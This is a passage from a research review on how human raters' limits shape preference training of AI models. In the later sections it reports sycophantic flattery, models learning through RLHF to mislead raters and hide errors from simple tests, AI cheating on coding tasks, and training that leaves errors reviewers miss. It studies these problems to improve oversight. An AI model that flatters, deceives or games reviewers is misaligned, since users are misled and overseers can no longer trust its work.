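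The philosopher David Enoch raised a related objection in 2005. We trust people to judge the time better with a good clock because there is a correct time to get closer to. But if values are what a person would want under ideal conditions, there is no separate fact to get closer to, and it is unclear what makes those conditions ideal. One reply is that people want things for what they really are, so correcting a factual error serves a desire they already have. This reply works for the petrol and the unread paragraph, but it gives no way to choose between two well-informed versions of the same person who want different things.

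Some limits are also part of what makes an activity worthwhile. Someone who loves crosswords would stop enjoying them if they could see every answer at once, but it would be odd to conclude that they never valued crosswords.

Recent papers on AI have kept parts of the idea without expecting a single answer. *Positive Alignment* (2026) doesn't assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. *Position* (2026) points out that knowing more and thinking better already require accuracy and competence, which developers can check today. It also holds that an AI should stay honest even if an idealised humanity would endorse some well-meant deception, which means that the AI should not always follow idealised wishes.

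The view is most useful when different ways of deliberating lead to the same verdict. Researchers could test for this by giving people more time and presenting the arguments in different orders. If their verdicts converged, that would be good evidence that cognitive limits had been interfering with their judgment.

### Human judgement as the final authority

Bridgers, Jain and colleagues begin from people's actual judgements. In *Human-AI complementarity*, they write that humans are "definitionally more accurate" than AI about human values. Charlie Steiner objected in a comment that people give different answers in different contexts and sometimes reject their own answers when asked about them, which would be a paradox if they were always accurate.

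Bridgers and colleagues replied by distinguishing two kinds of accuracy. People can be empirically inaccurate about their values, such as when they are rushed or lack expertise. But something is a human value only if humans hold it, so an AI's action can't be in line with human values if nobody would endorse it under the best conditions. They conceded that "accuracy" may be misleading here, and that they could have called humans the source of information about human values instead.

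Put that way, the claim is hard to dispute, but it settles much less. Physicians have authority over whether they want a safe answer, but they can be wrong about which answer is safe. With enough people, someone will endorse almost anything, so the test excludes few actions. The phrase "best conditions" also brings back the problem of idealisation. Steiner asked what happens if someone regards snap judgements as an important part of being human, and how a single notion of accuracy can apply when people's conclusions depend on what they happen to have read.

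Steiner would rather have AI learn a notion of values that allows for people's inconsistency and disagreement. A sufficiently capable AI could predict what a human committee would decide, making the meeting unnecessary. Bridgers and colleagues asked how anyone would know the predictions were right without consulting people. This is a strong argument for continuing to ask people, particularly as their values change. It doesn't require their answers to be right by definition, because people can make mistakes and still be the best available source.

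### Caring about what one can't understand

Another possibility is that people's limits also limit their values, so that they care only about things they could in principle understand or influence. The argument is that nobody can pursue an aim they can't think about, and that people can't have come to care about something too complicated for anyone to notice or change. If this is true, then even without a full theory of human values, an AI could avoid much harm by not making changes too intricate for people to follow.

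The main objection is that people can value something they can refer to but don't understand. Cooks pursued delicious food for thousands of years without knowing any chemistry or how the brain produces flavour. A parent in 1700 who wanted a healthy child had good reason to want water free of typhoid bacteria, even though nobody knew then that bacteria cause disease. A defender can answer that the parent understood illness and the cook could taste the food, so the unknown part was only a means to a familiar end. That answer doesn't work for someone who wants to do what is right but isn't sure what that is, because the unknown part is the end itself.

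The view also depends on what "in principle" means. If it covers anything people could grasp after unlimited learning, the boundary excludes very little, and finding it means working out what idealised people would understand. If it covers only what people can grasp unaided, the boundary excludes too much. The shoppers who would pay about the same to save 2,000 birds as 200,000 probably couldn't picture either number, but they could count and multiply, and some might have changed their answers if they had seen the two questions together. Treating anything they couldn't picture as outside their values would rule out in advance that the changed answers reflected those values.

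### Options with no ranking

All of these views allow that a person with enough capacity could rank any two options, which some philosophers deny. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother. Even if he had known exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer, he might have found neither option better. Two options are incomparable, or incommensurable in Wang's terms, when neither is better and they aren't equally good. Preferences are called incomplete when they leave some options incomparable.

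The standard way to tell incomparability from equality is the small-improvement test. Suppose someone has no preference between a trip to Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one to Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture. Then Lisbon becomes €10 cheaper still. The possible explanations for the original lack of preference predict different reactions:

| Explanation | After the discount | With more time to think |
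|---|---|---|
| The trips are equally good | Prefers Lisbon | Still finds the original trips equal |
| Noise hides a preference | Slightly more likely to pick Lisbon | The preference becomes clearer |
| The trips are incomparable | Still has no preference | May never rank them |

In practice, noise can look like incomparability, because a small discount may barely change a noisy person's choices. If the trips are equally good, β is 1 and the discount is worth 0.1 points, the noisy-choice formula predicts that the person will now pick Lisbon 52.5% of the time. Distinguishing that from 50% with reasonable confidence would take about 1,600 independent choices.

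Giving people more time to decide isn't a decisive test either. Wang holds that people can resolve a hard choice by deliberating, without learning anything new, and so form a preference they didn't have before. A ranking that appears after long thought may therefore be new. A minority of philosophers hold that, of any two options, either one is better or they are equal, and that hard choices are hard only because we don't know which is the case. If they are right, someone who never reaches a ranking may have failed to find one that exists.

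Experiments can at least avoid forcing people to choose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite two in which people showed signs of incomplete preferences. In one, Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl (2019) had people choose between bets with known and unknown odds, and let them leave the choice to chance. Someone with complete preferences should be indifferent at only one value of the known odds. Leaving the choice to chance over a range of values therefore suggests that a person's preferences are incomplete, although some people may just like randomising.

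Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti (2023) let people leave pairs of gambles unranked. About 40% of participants did so, though not often. People with precise beliefs about the odds left about as many pairs unranked as people with vague ones, which suggests that they did so more because of their tastes than because they were uncertain about the facts. People contradicted themselves more when they had to choose, so some of the inconsistency that researchers attribute to noise may come from forcing people to rank options they can't compare. The experiments used gambles for money, so they can't show how often people are unable to rank options in moral choices or in judgements of AI answers.

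More computing power doesn't necessarily close these gaps. Wang describes a project that simulated hundreds of ways to allocate donated livers across the United States. The simulations could rule out policies that did worse than another on some measures and better on none. They couldn't determine how many extra deaths would be acceptable in return for fairer access between regions, so the researchers left that choice to policymakers. Some of the remaining policies may still be comparable, since people may clearly prefer one trade-off to another.

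This is a reason to offer raters "I can't compare these" as a separate response from "about equal". An analyst who treats the two responses as the same would expect a small improvement to one answer to make the rater prefer it, and would give the answers equal scores that the rater never endorsed.

### What preferences leave out

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that even perfectly measured preferences wouldn't capture a person's values. A preference only ranks one option above another, without giving the reason. Values such as honesty, health and beauty also describe what is good about an option. Many psychologists think that people construct preferences when asked, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people construct them from such values.

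Two physicians could both prefer answer B about weight-loss surgery, one because it includes bone scans and the other because it reserves thiamine for patients who need it. If answer C recommends bone scans and thiamine for every patient, the first physician may like it even more, while the second may think it encourages needless treatment. An AI that learned only that both physicians preferred B would have no basis for predicting this disagreement.

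Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs those standards against each other where possible, and then acts. Separating the stages helps to show where a limit lies. A physician who misses the bone scans has a problem at the first stage, and one who clicks the wrong button has a problem at the last. At the middle stage, a physician who can't decide between thoroughness and restraint may lack the capacity to weigh them, or may have values that don't determine an answer.

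The model is harder to fit than a single score for each option, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that choices alone may not reveal people's standards. They suggest that language models could supply a rough understanding of concepts such as helpfulness, learned from human writing. Developers could also ask raters for their reasons, but people in the answer-swapping experiment often defended choices they hadn't made. It would be safer to check stated reasons against further choices. If the second physician cares about restraint, adding a recommendation of thiamine for every patient to answer B should make it less attractive to them, even if nothing else in it changes.

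## What an AI learns from raters with limits

The later stages of preference training can worsen the effects of raters' errors. To fit the reward model, developers have to assume something about how raters err, and a wrong assumption distorts the scores. They then train the AI to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, which can include answers that raters favoured by mistake. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative, trains the AI on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it relies on the same noisy-choice formula.

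*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the score an answer deserves, the score raters give it in the time they have, and the score a reward model gives it in imitation of the raters. If an AI exploits a flaw in the imitation, people can see that its answers are bad and reject them, but if it exploits a flaw in the raters' own judgement, they approve the bad answers.

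### Assuming the wrong β

Suppose the raters' true β is 0.5 and answer A is worth 2 points more than answer B. In the noisy-choice formula, β times the difference in value is 1, so raters pick A 73% of the time. A developer who assumes that β is 1 will conclude that A is worth only 1 point more. More ratings won't correct this error, because both combinations of β and value difference predict 73%.

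If β is 0.5 for every comparison, the error halves the differences between the answers' scores but doesn't change their ranking. It can still affect the trained AI, because developers usually penalise the AI for moving far from its original behaviour. Halving every score has the same effect as doubling that penalty, so the AI changes less than it should.

The error does more harm when β varies. Suppose raters judge formatting reliably (β = 2) but struggle to judge medical accuracy (β = 0.5). A developer who assumes β = 1 for both will read a 1-point improvement in formatting as 2 points, and a 2-point improvement in accuracy as 1 point. If the AI can make only one of these improvements, it will learn to improve the formatting, even though the raters value the gain in accuracy twice as much.

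### Biases that more data can't remove

Suppose two answers are equally good, but raters favour the longer one as if its length were worth a point. With a β of 1, they pick it 73% of the time. From 100 comparisons, a developer would estimate the longer answer's advantage at about 1 point, with a margin of error of 0.44. With 10,000 comparisons, the margin shrinks to 0.04. The true advantage is zero, so the extra data makes the developer more confident in a wrong estimate.

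Having several raters vote on each pair can make this worse. If five raters judge independently and the majority decides, the longer answer wins 88% of the time, which the formula converts to an advantage of nearly 2 points. Voting removes some of the random error that had made the bias look smaller.

Some evidence suggests that AI systems pick up such biases. In a 2023 experiment described by Wen and colleagues, Prasann Singhal and others fitted a reward model to votes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The AI they trained with it wrote long answers of lower quality. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises an analysis of Anthropic's rating data in which people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Training an AI to score well on reward models fitted to human preferences sometimes made it less truthful.

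The resulting tendency to tell users what they want to hear is called sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model flatter users too much. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives the example of a user who told the model they felt like both a "god" and a "prophet". The model replied, "That's incredibly powerful."

### How little one verdict conveys

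Even an unbiased verdict carries little information. Suppose a rater answers a yes-or-no question and is right 75% of the time, whichever answer is correct. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, the developer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. After the verdict, the remaining uncertainty is

−0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25 = 0.81 bits,

so the verdict has conveyed about 0.19 bits. Identifying one of 1,024 equally likely possibilities takes 10 bits, or at least 53 such verdicts, even if the developer chooses every question perfectly and the raters' errors are independent.

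Bits don't measure how important a verdict is. Ana, in the earlier example, always found the better of two safe answers but guessed when one was dangerous. If the developer knows which pairs contain a dangerous answer, Ana conveys 0.9 bits per verdict on average. Ben, who caught every dangerous error but guessed on the safe pairs, conveys 0.1 bits, although his verdicts matter more.

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, argues that raters' limited capacity puts a floor under an AI's error rate. In Cao's model, a person turns what they want into an internal judgement, then turns that judgement into feedback. Each step can pass on only so much information, and the capacity, C, is the smaller of the two limits, averaged over situations. In the simplest case, people might want any of M equally likely things, and an answer that suits one of them is wrong for all the others. Then

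chance of a wrong answer ≥ 1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M,

where C is in bits. If M is 1,024 and the feedback is one rating on a five-step scale, C is at most 2.3 bits, and the AI must be wrong at least 67% of the time. Getting this down to 10% would take at least 8 bits. The number of ratings in the dataset doesn't appear in the formula, so Cao concludes that more labels alone can't get an AI past this floor.

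That conclusion depends on the assumption that the AI gets only one rating about each target, meaning each thing a person might want. This often isn't true in preference training. If people's values stay the same from one question to the next, many ratings give information about the same target. Five independent ratings could carry up to 11.6 bits, which would bring the floor in the example down to zero.

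More data can't help when all raters miss the same thing, such as a last paragraph that nobody reads. The bound therefore describes errors that raters share better than it describes random errors.

The proof also assumes that the AI starts with no information about which target is right, whereas a language model has already learned a lot from human writing about what people want. Cao doesn't measure any rater's capacity, and calls this a priority for future research. Cao suggests that once an AI has learned everything useful in the feedback, further training fits it to raters' quirks, which would help explain sycophancy. The theory is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it.

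### Giving less weight to biased verdicts

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tried to correct for bias by giving each verdict its own β. They had a language model estimate D, the probability that a verdict reflects a cognitive bias, and set

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))).

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply β falls. For example, if k is 10 and θ is 0.5, a verdict that is 90% likely to be biased gets a β of 0.02, and one that is 10% likely gets 0.98. If three raters show a bias in this example and a fourth avoids it, the fourth rater's verdict initially has about 18 times as much influence on the reward model as the other three combined.

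The estimate depends on the answer the rater chose, so a rater who avoids a common trap keeps almost full influence. One such trap is the Linda problem, in which people read about a politically active woman and judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That judgment can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

The researchers tested the method on a collection of about 29,000 such problems, covering 29 kinds of bias. They simulated the raters, marking the biased answer as the preferred one in a set share of the comparisons. Before any preference training, the AI answered 42.4% of the test problems correctly. After training, the results were:

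| Share of labels favouring the biased answer | Correct answers with β fixed at 1 | Correct answers with adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 75% | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 83% | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The middle row also shows how training can amplify a bias. A quarter of the labels favoured the correct answer, but the AI trained with a fixed β almost never gave it. The reward model scored the biased answer higher on balance, and that was enough for the AI to learn to give it nearly every time.

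Most of the improvement seems to come from the language model that looked for biases. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β for the 21 kinds of bias where the model picked out the biased answer more than 85% of the time. It rose by at most 1 point for the four kinds where the model did little better than guessing. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the model where its judgements were systematically backwards. Training an AI directly on the language model's judgements would be a harder test than the researchers' comparisons with fixed and random values of β, because it would show whether the raters' labels added anything.

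These problems all have answers that are clearly better or worse by some standard. To use the method on a preference for long answers, a developer would first have to decide that the preference is a mistake. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting an AI overrule what people say they prefer risks paternalism, but think the risk is acceptable for biases that psychologists have studied for decades.

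### How much better, not just which is better

A rater who picks A over B shows which answer they think is better, but not by how much. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove that no training method using only these ordinal comparisons can reliably find the AI a developer would most prefer.

The proof needs only two AI systems and two prompts. Suppose system X answers a medical question better and system Y polishes a letter better. One developer cares more about the medical question and prefers X overall, while another cares more about the letter and prefers Y. The developers agree on which answer is better for each prompt, so their comparisons are identical. A training method that receives identical data has to choose the same system for both developers, and will be wrong for one of them.

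People choose more consistently when the difference between two options is larger, so the noisy-choice formula uses their consistency to estimate that difference. Whitfill and Slocum argue that consistency is a poor measure of importance. People would almost always reject an answer with an obvious spelling mistake, and would almost always reject dangerous medical advice if they recognised it, so the formula would assign equal value to fixing the spelling and removing the dangerous advice. Most datasets also contain only one verdict on each pair, so developers have to infer how consistent people are from verdicts on other pairs.

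Whitfill and Slocum instead asked five raters how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, and collected more than 25,000 judgements. The raters said this took roughly 6–10% longer than simply choosing. In one test, the candidate systems differed on only three prompts, so raters could say which system they preferred overall. Training on the stated amounts favoured the system raters preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for standard DPO.

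They also trained a full chatbot with each method. On new pairs of answers, the two versions favoured the one raters preferred about equally often, 51.6% with payments and 51.1% without. When pairs were weighted by the stated payment, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. The version trained on payments did worse where the answers differed mainly in style, at 55.6% compared with 66.7%. One would expect this if payments shift training towards more important differences.

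The raters didn't actually pay, and the amounts people say they would pay often don't reflect the size of what they are valuing. The shoppers in the bird survey said they would pay little more to save a hundred times as many birds. Raters might likewise offer only a few times as much to fix an error that does a hundred times the harm. Stated payments can supply information that choices lack, but developers can't assume the amounts are proportional to how much raters care.

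### Using response times

Response times might show how strong a preference is without an extra question. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses them to solve a problem that arises when raters want different things. Suppose 70% of raters think answer A is worth 1 point more than B, and 30% think B is worth 4 points more than A. On average, B is better by half a point. But with a β of 1, raters choose A 52% of the time, so a standard reward model would score A higher.

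In the drift-diffusion model, the raters who strongly prefer B also decide faster, in about half the time on average. Echenique and colleagues derive a formula that gives each choice a weight based on how long it took. Fast choices get large weights and very slow ones get weights near zero. Counting a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1,

average difference in value = average of (choice × weight).

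The method works even if each rater is anonymous and makes only one choice. The weights depend on how much evidence people require before deciding, which the method estimates from the frequency of very fast choices. In simulations and in data on choices between sooner and later payments, it did as well as a method given this threshold in advance. Estimates based only on choices stayed biased regardless of the amount of data.

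The method assumes that all raters have the same threshold. If some people are less cautious, they will decide faster and the formula will treat their preferences as stronger than they are. The average also gives more influence to people who feel strongly, and response times can't show whether that is fair.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves a related result for a reward model that adapts to new people from a few examples of their choices. The model can't adapt correctly to everyone from choices alone, but it can when given response times as well. This proof also uses a single fixed threshold.

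*ResponseRank* relies on weaker assumptions. It compares a rater's times only with the same rater's other times, and uses only their order, so a slow reader doesn't appear to have weak preferences about everything. With simulated response times, it needed 61–83% as much data to match the standard method, and shuffled times didn't produce the same benefit. But its experiments on language models used agreement between raters, instead of speed, as the sign of a strong preference.

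These results give developers a reason to record response times, which Echenique and colleagues say standard preference datasets leave out. The results don't show that response times will be informative for long answers, where raters spend most of the time reading. Researchers could test this by having people judge the same pairs several times and checking whether their faster verdicts are also more stable, after allowing for answer length.

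### What raters believe about the AI

A rater's verdict can also depend on how capable they think the AI is. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who expects the car to drive perfectly will prefer the short road. A car trained on that preference may drive off the cliff if it is less skilled than the rater expected.

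To test whether such beliefs matter, the researchers showed one group a video of a self-driving car driving well and another group a video of it crashing. A third group saw neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of videos of legal driving. In each pair, one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. People who had seen the crash preferred the cautious driving more than people who had seen the car drive well did.

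The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. The analysis covered 46 people in each group and included only their extremely confident answers. This is some evidence that beliefs affect verdicts, but it doesn't show how much they affect less confident verdicts.

The researchers also simulated a simple agent crossing a grid with a cliff, and varied how many of its moves were random. When half were random, simulated raters who expected perfect control produced an agent with an average score of −8.5, compared with −7.4 for raters who expected the right amount of randomness. When none were random, raters who expected half to be random produced an average score of 3.5, compared with 7.9 for raters with accurate beliefs. But when 10% were random, raters who expected perfect control did better than raters with accurate beliefs, scoring 3.1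 compared with 1.5.

Mistaken beliefs about the AI come from missing knowledge rather than a cognitive limit, but they cause a similar problem because they lead people with the same values to give different verdicts. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters typical examples of what the AI currently does. A developer could use this technique to manipulate the ratings by showing only the AI's successes.

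### Errors that reviewers miss

If people approve some wrong answers, training an AI to get their approval could make its errors more convincing. Wen and colleagues reported evidence of this in 2024, using small language models on two tasks. Raters had three minutes to decide whether the AI had correctly answered a question about a story of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and ten minutes to check each program it wrote.

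Preference training raised raters' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed the share of answers that were correct. Raters also became worse at spotting wrong answers. In the reading task, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. In the programming task, it rose by about 18 percentage points.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems in the code. During training, the program cut each story off after 482 tokens, so the AI usually lacked the information to answer correctly. The reward models received none of the story. Under these conditions, the AI could do little better than guess and then argue persuasively for its guess.

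Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the two reward models in the reading task. With the original code, the AI's scores rose while its accuracy fell slightly. When they used a newer AI and gave both it and the reward model the full story, scores and accuracy both rose. When they kept the newer AI but cut the stories again, accuracy was much lower than with the full stories, but training no longer made it worse. Missing text therefore explains much of the difference, though the original result also seems to have depended on the older AI or the way it answered.

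Wen's team replied that cutting long texts is common in such training, and that they had withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. The reply is partly reasonable, since many raters do judge answers without checking them. But an AI that can't read the source either is a poor model of ordinary training, so the experiment gives little idea of how often the problem occurs in practice.

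Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the tests with human raters or retrain the programming model. Training had also cut off about 30% of the programming problems, but the researchers would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the programming result. They also accept that training on human feedback can reward an AI for misleading people, and note that this has happened in commercial products trained on user feedback.

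The programming task shows how an AI could learn to hide errors without trying to deceive anyone. Raters typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the AI for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. After training, its programs contained fewer of the errors people usually look for, and some incorrect programs passed every test the raters wrote.

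Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that this could happen when AI systems do safety research and people review it. Training removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. Suppose an AI makes 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. If training eliminates exactly the kinds of error they catch, in proportion to how often they catch them, the numbers change as follows:

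| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| After training | 5 | 45 | 9 | 41 |

The AI now makes half as many errors, so the training has helped. But reviewers catch only 18% of the remaining errors, compared with 50% before. They will find 9 of the 50 errors and, if they still assume that they catch half, conclude that there were only 18.

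Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons why reviewers might miss more errors in AI research than in human research. An AI may make mistakes that no person would make and reviewers don't think to look for. It may also produce so much work that reviewers have to rush. If ten AI-written papers rest on the same mistaken assumption, reviewers may treat them as ten separate pieces of evidence.

Their paper is an argument rather than an experiment. The errors it cites in recent AI systems, such as cheating on impossible coding tasks, are often fairly easy to catch, so they don't show that training has already selected for hidden ones. The problem is also less serious when something other than human approval exposes the errors. If a program fails in use, for example, developers can discover a bug that its reviewers missed and train the AI on that failure. Bowkis and colleagues are most worried about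 judgements of whether a powerful AI is safe to release, because people might discover a mistake only after the AI has caused serious harm.

Developers who plant errors to estimate how much reviewers miss would need to repeat the test as training continues, because the mix of errors changes.

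## Helping raters with AI and by pooling judgements

Developers can collect raters' verdicts in ways that make errors rarer or less harmful. In AISI's *Cognitive Science*, part of a research agenda, the UK's AI Security Institute asks whether confidence weighting, pooling, discussion, more time or AI assistants would reduce the systematic errors that raters pass on in training. Researchers have also tried splitting a task into parts. Each remedy addresses a different limit:

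| Remedy | Limit it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pool several verdicts | Random error | Leaves errors that most raters share |
| Weight verdicts by confidence | Random error that varies between raters or items | Gives confident mistakes more weight |
| Let raters discuss | Facts or arguments that only some of them noticed | Members of a group may err together |
| Allow more time | Slow reading and weighing | Yields fewer verdicts, and raters may not use the time |
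| Split the task | Small working memory, limited attention | The parts can miss the point of the whole |
| Show AI suggestions | Missing knowledge, little time to search | Raters may copy the AI's mistakes |

### Pooling and confidence weighting

If five raters are each right 75% of the time on every item, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 90% of the time. The gain is usually smaller in practice. In *Human-AI complementarity*, 475 online raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the most common verdict of five or six raters was right 80.6% of the time. A likely reason is that people find the same sentences hard, so their errors aren't independent.

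Pooling also assumes everyone is answering the same question. When raters understand "helpful" differently, the majority verdict mostly shows which interpretation was more common.

Developers who weight by confidence can weight each verdict separately or give each rater a single weight. For example, Ana has to guess which answer is dangerous, and Ben has to guess which of two safe answers is better. A developer who follows whichever of them is surer on each pair will get every pair right. Ana has the higher average confidence, so a developer who follows the rater with the higher average will always follow her and miss half of the dangerous errors. Following the surer rater on each pair works perfectly here only because Ana and Ben both know when they are guessing.

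Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, tested whether real pairs of people can combine their confidence. Two people saw the same two brief displays of striped patches, and each had to say which display contained a patch with slightly higher contrast. When they disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint decision. The researchers measured each person's sensitivity, s, which is higher for people who can detect smaller differences. The results fitted a model in which partners tell each other how confident they are:

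pair's sensitivity = (s₁ + s₂) / √2.

The two partners' information adds up, but their combined noise is √2 times that of one person. Two equally good partners should therefore be 41% more sensitive together than alone. If one partner is only 30% as sensitive as the other, the pair reaches 1.3/√2, or 92%, of the better partner's sensitivity, so the better partner should decide alone. The pair outperforms its better partner only when the weaker partner is more than about 41% as sensitive as the better one.

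In 15 pairs with similar sensitivity, joint decisions were more accurate than the better partner's own. This advantage disappeared in a second experiment, where the researchers secretly made the displays harder for one partner on some trials. When one partner's sensitivity was below 40% of the other's, most pairs did worse than the better partner alone. Pairs who could share only their choices also failed to beat the better partner, even though they learned the right answer after each trial. Pairs who could talk still beat the better partner without being told the right answers.

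That last result is encouraging for AI ratings, where right answers are often unavailable. The limit on unequal partners is more worrying, because a specialist and a lay rater may differ widely in how well they judge a medical answer, and their confidence may not reveal the difference. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* describes how partners' confidence ratings tend to converge over repeated trials. Errors in the contrast task were also mostly random, whereas an AI trained to please raters may produce answers that most of them misjudge with confidence. Confidence weighting would then make the pooled verdict worse.

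### Discussion and more time

Averaging and voting work best when people's errors are independent, but discussion tends to make opinions more alike. Even so, Mercier and Claidière note in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?* that discussion in small groups has improved people's answers.

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) studied this with 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires. Participants first had 20 seconds to answer each of eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Then, in groups of five, they had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of them. Afterwards, everyone could revise their own answers to all eight. The main comparison covered the 280 groups with complete data.

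The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 members' first guesses. The group answers were also less biased than the average of the same members' first guesses, and averaging alone can't reduce bias. Discussion made answers within a group more alike but increased the differences between groups, so it helped to combine answers from several groups. One group's answer, or the average of two, was no better than the average of the same five or ten people's first guesses.

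People's second guesses were barely better than their first on questions they hadn't discussed, so the benefit didn't come simply from thinking again. In a follow-up with 100 students, participants said they had mainly shared arguments and reasoned together. The next most popular description was that they had followed whoever sounded most confident.

Discussion could help raters of AI outputs in a similar way. One physician who had read to the end of answer B could tell the others about the bone scans. But Navajas and colleagues limit their conclusion to general-knowledge questions, such as the height of a tower, which have factual answers and give people no reason to vote strategically. Raters who disagree because they want different things might also reach a consensus, and the developer would not see that they had disagreed. Discussion also costs more per verdict, since 20 raters in groups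 of five produce four verdicts on an item instead of 20. A fair test would be to plant errors in some answers and compare discussion with separate ratings at the same total cost.

Giving raters more time is a simpler remedy, but the time should go to moderately difficult choices. AISI notes that the best policy is to decide quickly on both very easy and very hard choices, because more thought changes little in either case. Practice may help more than extra time on each item. In a later round of the Gemini experiment, unassisted raters from the same pool were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%. The researchers attribute the gain to practice, though better raters may also have been more likely to return.

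### Splitting a task into parts

A rater who can't keep a whole problem in mind may be able to handle it in pieces. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried this on questions where OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had low confidence. The AI split each question into about nine smaller ones and proposed answers. Raters answered the roughly one-fifth of these where the AI had low confidence, and the AI combined all the answers into a final one.

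Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long stories, by 18 on very hard exam questions and by 10 on questions that needed a web search. It fell by 42 points on graduate-level science questions. Each figure is based on few cases, because the test had only 122 questions across eight datasets. The gain on long stories is also weak evidence about whether AI can help human memory, because the AI passed only 0.5% of the smaller questions about those stories to raters.

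Splitting a judgement into smaller questions did not improve performance in three tests of spotting deception. In one case, the AI split a conversation about gardening into questions about gardening and never asked whether the assistant in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. Each question may be easy to judge, but someone still has to choose questions that answer the original one.

### Where people and AI make different mistakes

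People can improve on an AI's judgements only if they are right about some of the items it gets wrong. The possible gain from combining human and AI judgements is called complementarity. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* measured it using 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items from eight datasets. Raters judged, for example, whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, and which of two replies a person had preferred. In each condition, a committee of three people rated each item, and their most common answer counted as the committee's judgement.

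Unassisted committees were right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%. The researchers define two measures of how their errors differ:

opportunity = share of items where the committee is right and the AI is wrong

risk = share of items where the committee is wrong and the AI is right.

For every 1,000 items, the results were:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 498 | 127 |
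| Committee wrong | 155 | 220 |

The opportunity is therefore 12.7% and the risk 15.5%. Someone who always knew which source to trust would be right on 498 + 127 + 155 = 780 items, or 78.0%. A realistic rule does worse. Suppose a rule normally uses the AI's answer but switches to the committee's on some items, including 50 of the 127 where switching helps and 40 of the 155 where it does harm. It gets 653 + 50 − 40 = 663 items right, only one percentage point better than the AI alone, because the 40 errors it introduces offset most of the 50 it corrects.

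People could have corrected more of Sonnet's errors than a second AI could. If the better answer were always chosen, Sonnet and a human committee would have scored 79.1% on the test items, compared with 74.9% for Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. People were particularly useful on household tasks, where they correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that they accepted.

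The researchers chose hard datasets, on which a screening model was less than 70% accurate, so these figures don't describe AI's everyday work. For example, they excluded a test of finding hidden backdoors in code because the screening model scored 95.8%. On such a test, people could correct the AI on at most 4.2% of items.

### When help makes people repeat the AI's mistakes

The researchers then tested two kinds of help. In one, raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason but without Sonnet's confidence. In the other, Gemini split the task into parts, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. To avoid the gardening problem, Gemini also had to state the overall aim and explain how each part related to it.

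| Committee accuracy | Suggestions from Sonnet | Task splitting by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| All items | From 62.5% to 61.7% | From 62.5% to 64.5% |
| Items that AI got wrong | From 36.7% to 20.6% | From 36.2% to 21.8% |
| Items that AI got right | Up 7.3 points | Up 11.5 points |

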